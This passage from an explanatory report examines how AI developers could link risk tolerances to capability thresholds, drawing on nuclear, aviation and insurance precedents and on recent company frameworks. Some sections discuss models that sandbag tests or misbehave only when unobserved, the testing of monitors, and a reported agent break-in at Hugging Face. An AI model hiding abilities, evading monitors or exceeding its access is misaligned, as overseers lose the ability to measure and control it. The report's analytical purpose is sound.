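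SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simple one, in which each step of an attack either succeeds or fails and depends only on the step before it and the benchmark score. Jackson and colleagues want networks that take in threat reports, red-teaming results and field data as these arrive. They treat an expert's opinion as a set of observations whose size reflects the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of AI-written phishing messages succeed, and this opinion counts as much as 20 messages, 2 of them successful. In a trial of 80 messages, 24 succeed. The new estimate is (2 + 24)/(20 + 80), or 26%. If the opinion had counted as much as 500 messages, the trial would hardly have changed the estimate, which would be under 13%. So the weight matters as much as the opinion, at least until there are plenty of data.

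Jackson and colleagues describe a method but don't propose a definitive threshold. They point to other fields where researchers have built such networks with few data, including ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants. These precedents are encouraging, but AI systems gain new abilities every few months, unlike ships and chemical plants. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers, and that there may not be enough data for a complex network. They also warn that security companies' reports, one of the main sources, may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for their products.

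Their main complaint is that existing thresholds are strict cut-offs, which treat a model as safe below the line and dangerous above it, although the risk changes gradually. With a network, a company could see how close its model was to the line and which new ability would be most likely to take it across. This is useful even if the probabilities are rough, because a company can compare two changes to the same network more reliably than it can justify the total probability.

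### Biology

In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey on biological weapons, experts reportedly put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched expert virologists on a test. A company needs an estimate of this form to derive a threshold, because it links a test result to a yearly probability. Checking the estimate against experience is impractical. By the rule of three, ruling out even the 1.5% rate would take 200 years without such an epidemic.

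Luca Righetti, on bioterrorism, and John Halstead and Righetti, on computer worms, start from hypothetical results of benchmarks and uplift studies. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti assumes, for example, that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, then estimates how much likelier this makes an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. A laboratory could in principle measure the 10-point increase, so nobody has to guess what a written test implies for practical work.

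The effect of a 10-point rise on risk depends on the starting share of people who can make the pathogen. If ten people a year try to cause an epidemic, 1% of them can make the pathogen, and those who can have a 1% chance of completing the remaining steps, the yearly risk is 10 × 1% × 1%, or 0.1%. If AI raises the share who can make the pathogen from 1% to 11%, the risk rises to 1.1%. If half of them could already make it without AI, the same 10-point rise would add only a fifth to the risk. The number of people who try and their chance of completing the remaining steps are still guesses, and no laboratory can measure them.

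In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of the laboratory part with 153 novices. The main outcome was achieved by 4 of the 77 participants who had help from language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 who did not (6.6%), so one more success in the first group would have made the rates practically equal. When the researchers pooled the separate laboratory tasks, they estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

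The trial is the best evidence of its kind, because researchers observed what people did instead of asking experts what people would do. It doesn't support the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. On the main outcome, a rough calculation gives a ratio between about 0.2 and 2.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

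The survey's fivefold rise and the trial's factor of 1.4 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the experts were wrong. The survey covers every route to an epidemic, including those open to skilled people, and AI might also lead more people to try. Small gains also multiply across steps. If a model made each of five necessary steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attempt would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Replacing 1.4 with the ends of its interval gives anywhere from a fifth of the original chance to more than 120 times that chance. The trial's main outcome is only weak evidence against such compounding, because there were nine successes in total.

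The trial is more useful for an inability argument than for an estimate of probability. A developer can cite the low success rate with help, 5.2%, to argue that its model doesn't get novices past the laboratory step, whatever the ratio is. The developer would still have to repeat the trial for newer models, which may do better, and a laboratory trial takes much longer than a computer test.

### What would show that an estimate is right

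Researchers can test expert estimates of the probability of harm by checking whether the experts agree, whether they do well on questions with known answers, and whether their predictions come true.

Agreement is the easiest kind of evidence to obtain and the least informative. In the pilot, five minutes of conversation was enough to produce agreement. SaferAI's language model gave answers close to those of one of the pilot's two groups, and its estimates for two benchmarks that test similar abilities were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the model is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong. Murray and colleagues concede that comparing two methods cannot exclude the possibility that both are wrong.

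A better use of agreement is to check whether experts know when their estimates are uncertain. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of ability.

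Questions with known answers can expose overconfidence quickly. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities that the organisers already know, such as last year's average ransom payment. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert has only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer right, so a score of 14 would be a good reason to give that person less weight. SaferAI gave its experts calibration exercises, but the simulation picks each expert equally often. Weighting the experts by their scores would be an easy way to improve the cybercrime estimates. It would help less for epidemics, where the sceptics' doubts about track records apply.

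The remaining way to test these models is to compare their predictions with what happens. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think companies tracking cybercrime should be able to detect the rise. They say that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and damage did not increase, this would be strong evidence against the model.

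But the result of this test would be hard to interpret. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation. Ransom payments also vary widely from year to year. AI systems keep improving while losses change, so it is hard to attribute a change to a particular system. And because the models assume unrestricted access and passive defenders, modellers could attribute a failed prediction to good safeguards or better defence unless they stated in advance how much of each they expected. A predicted tenfold rise would probably still be visible, but the difference between the pilot's two groups, a factor of 2.3 against 1.3 on one step, could easily be too small to detect.

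Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. They mention a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, and an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. But a single event is weak evidence for or against a probability, and people who build a network after an incident will tend to include the arrows that lead to it.

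A cleaner option, which Murray and colleagues also favour, is to publish predictions for uplift studies before anyone runs them. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, forecasters could have predicted what share of novices would succeed with and without a model. A series of such predictions would show whether experts can judge single steps of an attack. It would test the part of the calculation that connects a benchmark to what people can do, but not the estimates of the number of attackers or the final damage.

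### The precedent of terrorism insurance

Insurers already price events with almost no historical record, such as terrorist attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering terrorism in the United States. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to paying part of the losses from a very large attack. Specialist firms built models for this market, using expert judgments of which targets terrorists might choose, what weapons they might use and how likely an attack is. These models are structured much like SaferAI's.

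Insurers can do business using elicited probabilities, so sceptics go too far when they claim that such numbers are worthless. But an insurer can tolerate more error in the number than a regulator can. Suppose an insurer covers a building for $50 million and believes the yearly chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. If it charges $15,000, the true chance can be three times its estimate and it will still break even on average. It can also change the price next year or stop offering the cover, and the contract limits its losses. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have not agreed to a price.

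Insurers also don't rely on the probability alone. They limit how much property they cover in one neighbourhood, so that a single bomb of an assumed size cannot bankrupt them. They can set this limit without estimating how likely the bomb is. The limit resembles a capability threshold because it restricts what could happen instead of how often. The government bears much of the loss in the extreme cases, where the estimates are least reliable. Insurance is therefore a precedent for using rough probabilities to compare risks and set prices. It is a much weaker precedent for allowing a dangerous activity because an elicited probability is below a limit, as a risk tolerance for AI would require.

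### Why loss of control is harder to model

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover loss of control, since this too involves an actor, a sequence of events and a measurable harm. But several of the method's quantities lose their meaning there. Researchers can ask how much AI multiplies the danger of misuse because people attacked computers and made poisons before language models existed, but there is no such baseline for an AI system that escapes human control. A similar gap appears in cybercrime if a kind of attack has never happened. Murray and colleagues point out that the baseline number of attackers is then zero, and multiplying zero always gives zero, so someone has to guess the absolute number.

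The number of actors is also unclear. A modeller can count twenty criminal groups as twenty actors because they are separate people, who may have different skills and be caught at different times. It is harder to count a million copies of a model that a company runs with the same dangerous tendency. If the copies would all misbehave in the same rare situation, counting a million actors greatly exaggerates the number of independent attempts. Treating them as one actor ignores that they could act in a million places.

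When modelling misuse, the experts can assume that the criminals want to attack and estimate only whether they will succeed. For loss of control, much of the uncertainty is whether the AI model would attempt anything harmful at all. Benchmarks such as Cybench measure what a system can do, so a higher score doesn't show whether it would attempt harm. Testers can run a model through thousands of situations and look for harmful behaviour, but a model that misbehaves only when nobody appears to be checking would pass as easily as a harmless one.

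A probability of harm calculated from test results depends on how reliable the tests are. Murray and colleagues note that their results assume accurate evaluations, and that the chance that a test missed abilities, including through sandbagging, would dominate every other quantity if they included it. Suppose a calculation gives a yearly risk of 0.1% if the tests are accurate and 5% if the model has hidden its abilities, and there is a 10% chance that it has. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. About 85% of that risk comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong, so more careful work on the other quantities would hardly change the total.

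Developers can measure some parts of a loss-of-control model. They can plant examples of harmful behaviour in a system's output and count how many its monitors catch, much as an engineer tests a shutdown valve. If the monitors catch 99 of every 100, the risk from detectable misbehaviour falls by about a factor of 100, provided the planted examples resemble what a real model would do. This test doesn't show how often a real model would misbehave.

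## When a surrogate measure can be trusted

A company that limits what its model can do also has to make assumptions about the other factors that affect the risk. Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" because the danger also depends on how many people want to do harm, how able and willing they are to do it, and how well society has prepared. According to the OECD's account of the AI Action Summit, specialists there also found it hard to translate between limits on risk and limits on capability.

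Let R(c, x) be the yearly risk from a model with ability c, where x stands for all the other factors: the number and intentions of would-be attackers, their access to the model, its safeguards and society's defences. Let T be the risk tolerance. A capability threshold c* keeps the risk within the tolerance only if

R(c, x) ≤ T for every c up to c* and every plausible x.

This is a strict test. In the earlier invented example, a threshold at a test score of 43% kept the risk at 1% a year when there were 20 would-be attackers. If there are 40, the same score allows a risk of 2%, so the threshold fails the test unless we can rule out 40. We could relax the test by averaging over the possible values of x, but we would then need a probability for each value, and we adopted capability thresholds to avoid estimating those probabilities.

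A surrogate measure can be trusted if it meets four conditions. Risk has to rise with the quantity being limited, so that staying below the limit avoids the worst cases. There has to be a known upper bound on how much risk comes with a given amount of that quantity. That bound has to hold at least until the next check. The limit also has to cover all of the risk that the tolerance applies to.

### Core damage as a surrogate for deaths

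The best-documented surrogates come from nuclear power. In 1986 the NRC adopted two health goals. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of being killed by all other accidents. For someone within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

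To check a plant against these goals directly, analysts have to calculate how often the reactor core would be damaged, how much radioactive material would escape, and how many people it would kill. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced reactors, explains in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) that keeping the full calculation up to date for every plant may be impractical. The NRC's staff therefore stop before estimating deaths. They compare the core damage frequency with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the large early release frequency with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The second measure is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could leave.

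An appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) shows the multiplication that connects these limits to the health goals. The study is a research report and does not represent the agency's official position.

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health goal (0.1% of that risk) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
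| Surrogate and its limit | Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | Core damage, 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the accident kills a given resident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Yearly risk to the resident at the limit | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Margin below the health goal | 1.7 times | 5 times |

The 3% and the 0.4% are the conversion factors. Nobody can know how an accident will unfold or whether people will evacuate in time, so the calculation assumes something close to the worst. For prompt deaths, it assumes a large hole in the containment building and an unfiltered release before people can evacuate. For cancer, it assumes the containment is open in every accident that damages the core, and it uses a value from the pessimistic end of a very uncertain range. Both factors come from a study of one plant, Surry in Virginia.

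The analysts applied the formal test by picking roughly the worst plausible x and checking that the result stayed below T. They didn't need to know the conversion factors exactly. Dividing the health goal by the surrogate limit shows that the prompt-death goal is met as long as a large early release kills a given resident less than 5% of the time. The corresponding figure for core damage and cancer is 2%.

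The nuclear surrogate has weak points. The 3% applies to accidents that start inside the plant, such as a broken pipe, whereas an earthquake that damages the plant could also block the roads people need to escape. The core damage frequency is also calculated, and an earlier NRC study gave it as a distribution because nobody can calculate it with certainty. The surrogate is therefore still a probability, but it is more closely tied to pump and valve failures, which engineers can count.

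Later work suggests that the conversion factor for prompt deaths was much too high. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, cites a figure of 1.5 in a million for one plant, even for the most serious releases analysts might expect, which is 20,000 times lower than 3%. The error did no harm to the public because the analysts had deliberately chosen a cautious figure. If they had used a best guess and been wrong by the same factor in the other direction, the limit would have been useless.

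The NRC's advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for core melting in 1980, six years before the health goals and a decade before the plant study that provided the conversion factors. So the agency checked an existing limit on core damage against its risk tolerance and found that it was strict enough. This worked because the limit turned out to meet the tolerance by a generous margin. Koessler and colleagues recommend the reverse order for AI, in which the risk tolerance comes first and helps a company set its capability threshold.

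Another surrogate failed because it was too strict. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define the term. The advisory committee wanted surrogates to be simpler than the goals they replaced and not so conservative that they became a new policy. In 1993, after years of trying to define a large release, the staff concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop work on it. Similarly, a company that assumed the worst about every factor in x could set a capability threshold so low that it ruled out almost any useful model.

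The Commission never wrote the surviving surrogates into its policy statement, and in 1990 it told the staff not to impose such limits as requirements. The staff use them mainly to judge proposed changes. If a plant exceeds a limit, they expect its owner to propose only changes that lower the frequency or leave it unchanged. Even regulators with a documented conversion between surrogate and risk have treated the surrogate limit as guidance.

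### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Aviation software relies on a different kind of surrogate, one that nobody converts to a risk. Like a neural network, software has no parts whose failures engineers can count, so the obvious way to measure its failure rate is to run it and wait for it to fail.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed why statistical testing can't practically establish that software is reliable enough for uses where a failure kills people. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours, as for an airliner, would take some 340,000 years of running without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Whenever a test revealed a fault, the programmers would fix it, and strictly speaking the count would start again because the software had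 changed.

Reliability growth models are meant to shorten software testing. Testers record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers remove faults, then extrapolate from that trend. Butler and Finelli found that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. If any two versions share just one in a thousand of their failures, two will fail together about once every 33 million hours, or 30 times the limit. Testers would have to wait almost 4,000 years on average to see this once. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded that experiments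 can't justify the assumption of independence at these very low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers justify a stronger claim, but not one strong enough for these rates. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure per billion hours had prompted the work.

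Aviation regulators responded by requiring a level of rigour instead of a failure rate. The manufacturer works out the worst effect a software failure could have, which sets the software's level, from A for catastrophic effects down to E for none. The higher the level, the more checking the developers have to do and document. At level A, for example, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are turning, they have to show that changing either condition alone changes the outcome. Nobody claims that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

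There is also limited evidence that the extra rigour works. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) complained that this kind of test coverage was extremely costly and that studies had yet to substantiate its benefits. It recommended that developers produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, as in a safety case. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, wanted engineers to design life-critical systems simply enough for mathematical proof. Proof is an alternative to waiting for failures, but it requires a precise statement of what the system should do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose AI model.

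### Which precedent fits capability thresholds

Capability thresholds, as companies write them, are much closer to software levels than to core damage limits. An aircraft manufacturer must check software more thoroughly the worse a failure could be, and an AI company must use stronger safeguards the more harm someone could do with its model. In both cases, nobody says how much risk is left afterwards.

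SaferAI is trying to build the kind of surrogate measure used in nuclear regulation. Its Cybench example links a test score to a yearly risk with the same kind of multiplication the NRC uses. But the NRC's conversion factors came from years of research on what happens when a reactor melts down, while the AI factors would come mostly from expert judgement.

The software precedent offers AI developers some reassurance, since people fly every day in aircraft whose software nobody has shown to meet a numerical limit. But aviation has advantages that frontier AI lacks. Flight software does a defined job, manufacturers can't change it freely once regulators have approved it, and designers can back it up with other equipment. If a fault causes a crash, regulators can ground the fleet and have the fault corrected, whereas the worst AI harms might leave no chance to learn from the first case.

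### Ability and tendency

For deliberate misuse, it is reasonable to assume that risk rises with ability, because a model that can solve harder problems is, all else being equal, more useful to an attacker. The assumption is wrong for some other harms. For example, the mistranslations that worry Khlaaf and Myers West become rarer as models improve, so an upper limit on ability does nothing to prevent them.

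The assumption is least safe for loss of control, because the risk depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Suppose two hypothetical models each handle a billion tasks a year. The more capable one attempts something seriously harmful in one task in 10 billion and succeeds half the time, so it causes an average of one serious incident every 20 years. The less capable one makes an attempt in one task in 10 million and succeeds 5% of the time, so it causes an average of five a year. A capability threshold between the two would restrict the safer model but not the more dangerous one.

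Limiting a model's tendency to attempt harm as well would give testers the same problem that Butler and Finelli described. To show that a model makes a harmful attempt in fewer than one in 10 million tasks, they would need about 30 million test tasks without an attempt. For one in 10 billion, they would need about 30 billion. The tasks would also have to resemble real use closely enough to include the rare situations that trigger harmful attempts, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that harmful attempts occur, but a handful of incidents gives only a rough idea of their rate.

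A limit on ability avoids this problem when the model can't do the harmful thing. As in the inability argument, if the chance of success is practically zero, so is the risk, however inclined the model is to try. Once the model has the ability, its test scores are no longer much help in estimating the risk, and the company needs evidence about the model's tendency to try, which is very hard to get. The company can instead assume that the model will try and rely on monitoring to stop it. Testers can measure a monitor's miss rate down to perhaps one in a thousand in a reasonable time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly thought that the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

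### The same ability in other hands

The conversion factor for a reactor has a physical basis. A core contains a limited amount of radioactive material, and the dose generally falls with distance. Even if the analysts' 3% was far too low, no accident can kill more than 100% of the people nearby, so the prompt-death risk at the limit could be at most 33 times higher than they calculated. An attacker's chance of success also can't exceed 100%, but there is no such ceiling on the number of people who might try.

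Changing how people access the model can by itself change the factor a great deal. The invented model that scored 80% poses a risk of 1% a year when the company runs it as a monitored service that refuses to help with 79% of attempts. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals with further training, and the risk is 4% a year at the same test score.

The company also can't take the weights back. If it discovers after a year that the hosted model is more dangerous than it thought, it can shut the service down, having run a 1% risk. With open weights, the 4% annual risk continues for as long as the model remains useful to attackers, and over five years it adds up to about 18%. People may also make the model more capable through further training, so the score from before the release may be too low.

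A company that never publishes its weights still has to consider theft. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights and posts them online at the start of the year. The average risk for the year is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 4%, or 1.15%, which is above the tolerance. The company could strengthen its safeguards a little to compensate, but it might not think to do so if its framework treated theft and misuse separately.

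One remedy is to publish a separate threshold for each kind of release. In the same example, open weights would be acceptable up to a score of 43%, and a monitored service whose safeguards block 60% of attempts would be acceptable up to 64%. This accounts for access but not for the number of attackers or the state of society's defences. The company controls neither, so it would have to use a pessimistic value for each, as the NRC's analysts did for evacuation.

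### How long a conversion lasts

Even in nuclear power, the figures behind the surrogates have changed, although the surrogates still hold. The NRC's figure of 5 in 10,000 for the yearly risk of accidental death is based on 1970s data, when road accidents made up about half of it. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the risk rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the 0.1% rule would allow reactors to become a third more dangerous because of an overdose epidemic, and the Alliance doubts that overdoses belong in the figure. The yearly risk of dying of cancer fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022, which reduces the margin in the cancer calculation from 5 times to 3.5.

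A surrogate measure can be trusted only for the technology it was developed for. The NRC could define its surrogates because researchers had spent many years studying severe accidents in light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. The Alliance warns that comparing surrogates developed for different kinds of reactor can easily misrepresent the risk. For new designs that don't use ordinary water, the NRC has endorsed an industry method that uses the health goals directly. Designers add up the risk from all the accidents they analyse and compare the sum with 5 in 10 million for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancer.

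Frontier AI changes more in a year than reactors have in decades. A score of 43% on a fixed test may indicate a different level of risk after attackers have learned to use the model well or someone has built better tools around it. Suppose, for illustration, that such improvements raise an attacker's chance of success at a given score by 20% every three months. A company that set its threshold with a twofold safety margin would use up that margin in less than a year, and a fivefold margin would last a little over two years.

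A company could reasonably give each capability threshold an expiry date, based on the threshold's margin and how fast the company expects the conversion from risk to capability to drift. On that date, it would recalculate the threshold from its risk tolerance. Better defences could also allow a higher threshold.

### Risks outside the limit

A surrogate can work well for the harm it represents and still miss other harms. The NRC's health goals are about deaths, and the agency has no goal for land contamination. Its staff pointed out in 1997 that land contamination can be a major effect of an accident, as at Chernobyl, but in 2000 they advised against a separate goal because the consequences were too hard to predict. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission again decided against changing the framework and asked for better guidance on costs and benefits. A plant could therefore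 meet both health goals even if an accident there would leave a large area uninhabitable, as long as people got away in time.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, criticised plant risk studies for considering only damage to the reactor core, although the used fuel stored in pools is also a serious health hazard. A limit on core damage can't restrict releases from other sources.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance points out that when regulators limit the frequency and consequences of each possible accident separately, a reactor design can meet every limit and still have significant total risk, because it has many possible accidents that are each unlikely. The Alliance therefore wants a limit on cumulative risk.

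AI companies mostly set separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and other areas, so they can miss the risk from abilities that work together. Suppose the baseline risk of a certain biological attack is 0.1% a year and the tolerance is 1%. A model's help with laboratory work makes the attack five times as likely, which raises the risk to 0.5%. Its help with hacking, which lets the attackers get past a supplier's checks on who may buy dangerous materials, also makes the attack five times as likely. Two teams that each test for one of these abilities would both report that the model is below its threshold. But the abilities help with different steps, so together they make the attack 25 times as likely and raise the risk to 2.5%.

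A rule of thumb from nuclear regulation would help. In 1985 an NRC steering group proposed, and the advisory committee agreed, that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical goal. Under that rule, each ability in the example could add only 0.1 percentage points, which would at most double the baseline risk. The two together would then quadruple it to 0.4%, still within the tolerance. The rule is crude, though. With four such abilities the risk would be 1.6%, so the company would still have to look for combinations.

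### Adding up risk across developers

Ten developers could each stay within the risk limit they promised and together still exceed the risk society would accept. If each accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1% a year, and about 9.5% over ten years.

Nuclear goals mostly avoid this problem because the NRC protects the person who lives near a plant, and few people live near several. Building another plant in a different state hardly changes the risk to people near the first. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could reach everyone, wherever the developer is. Each person's risk is therefore the total across all developers, and it grows whenever a new company reaches the frontier. To keep the total at 1%, the ten developers would each have to halve their risk if ten more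 joined them.

Adding up companies' risks works best for loss of control, because each company's systems could escape its control separately. Misuse risks are less separate, since the same attackers can try one company's model after another. The 80%-scoring model, behind safeguards that deny help to 79% of attempts, adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly risk. By simple addition, ten companies with equally good models and safeguards would add 8 points.

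That is too high, because the risk is only 4% even if every attacker gets full help. How close the total comes to 4% depends on whether the same people defeat all ten sets of safeguards. If they do, the other attackers gain nothing from having more models to try, and the risk stays at 1%. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all ten stop an attacker is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%, and the risk is 3.6%. About nine in ten attackers would then get help from at least one model, even though each company could truthfully report that its own safeguards stop four attempts in five.

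Koessler and colleagues describe how the FAA replaced separate rocket-launch limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, about the sum of the old limits. One launch operator is responsible for all three hazards and can trade them off against each other. No AI company is responsible for its competitors' models, so a limit on the total risk from all companies' models would need a regulator or an agreement to divide it.

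Without such a division, competitors can loosen each other's limits. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a company should count the models it expects from rivals when it estimates how much risk its own model adds. If it does, each company may conclude that its model adds little risk because the others are about to release something just as dangerous, and all of them may release on that reasoning.

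## Whether capability thresholds have held in practice

A capability threshold limits risk only if the company that set it acts when a model reaches it. The company could instead move the threshold or decide that the model falls just short of it. By late 2026, several models had reached or approached their developers' thresholds, so we can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

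Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria taken from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by using practices that others already have.

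The companies did worst at analysing and evaluating risk, where even that imaginary company would score only 39%. None of the twelve defines its risk tolerance by both severity and probability. xAI gives a severity for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but like OpenAI it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Read literally, a limit without a probability forbids any chance of the harm, and no developer could show that its models comply. The real limit must therefore be a probability above zero, but readers can't tell what it is.

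Stelling and colleagues also found no framework that set a measurable minimum for safeguards, such as a rule that jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) must succeed less than 1% of the time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for committing to stop when safeguards fall short.

SaferAI graded companies against its own ideal, and it had helped G42, the Emirati company that placed third, write its framework. It also scored only what companies publish, so a careful company that writes little would do badly. The finding about tolerances is more reliable, because anyone can search the twelve documents for a probability. But it describes the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored.

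Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates". It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. xAI removed its draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft wasn't binding, and xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it gave no clear explanation.

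### The meaning of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI has several times acted on a threshold before it was sure a model had reached it. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it set out stronger safeguards. In February 2026 it released the first model that, as a precaution, it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

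OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and monitored the rest for risky actions. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

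Nobody can rule anything out with certainty, so a company that says it can't rule out an ability is judging that the chance a model has it is too high to ignore. OpenAI has not said what probability it considers too high.

A stated risk tolerance would supply that figure. In the earlier invented example, the yearly risk was 0.2% without AI and 4% if everyone could freely use the model that scored 80%. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its new model is that capable or no help to attackers at all, and puts the probability of the first at q. If it released the model without safeguards, the risk would be

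q × 4% + (1 − q) × 0.2%

With a 1% tolerance, the company could go ahead if q was below 21%. With a 0.3% tolerance, q would have to be below about 3%. Two companies that both put q at 10% could therefore make opposite decisions, each consistent with its own risk tolerance.

The same problem comes up when a company decides that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had committed to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had already delayed parts of the model's development, so it no longer had a reason to halt when it declared the threshold crossed.

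Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are one of several layers of protection, so the whole system probably blocks more. But OpenAI's framework sets no minimum refusal rate, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have held Astra back if it had refused only 85%.

### Tests that the models have outgrown

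Companies say "cannot rule out" more often now partly because their tests no longer measure well how capable the models are. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a private version from 20 flaws made public more recently.

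A test of twenty problems gives only a rough estimate of a model's ability. A model that solved ten of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the earlier example had used such a short test, that range would extend well above and below the 43% threshold.

METR has the same difficulty with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A company could not use those tasks to enforce a threshold of 40 hours, for example, because it couldn't reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon.

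When a model reaches the top score on a test, the score shows only the minimum it can do. In the invented example, a score of 100% corresponds to a success rate of about 4.2% per attack. But a far more capable model, which might raise the rate to 40%, would also score 100%, so the company couldn't tell from the score which model it had. To keep the risk at 1% a year, safeguards would have to block 90% of attempts to get help from the first model and 99% from the second.

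In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. By August, its best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still judged that it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

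### A threshold with a number in it

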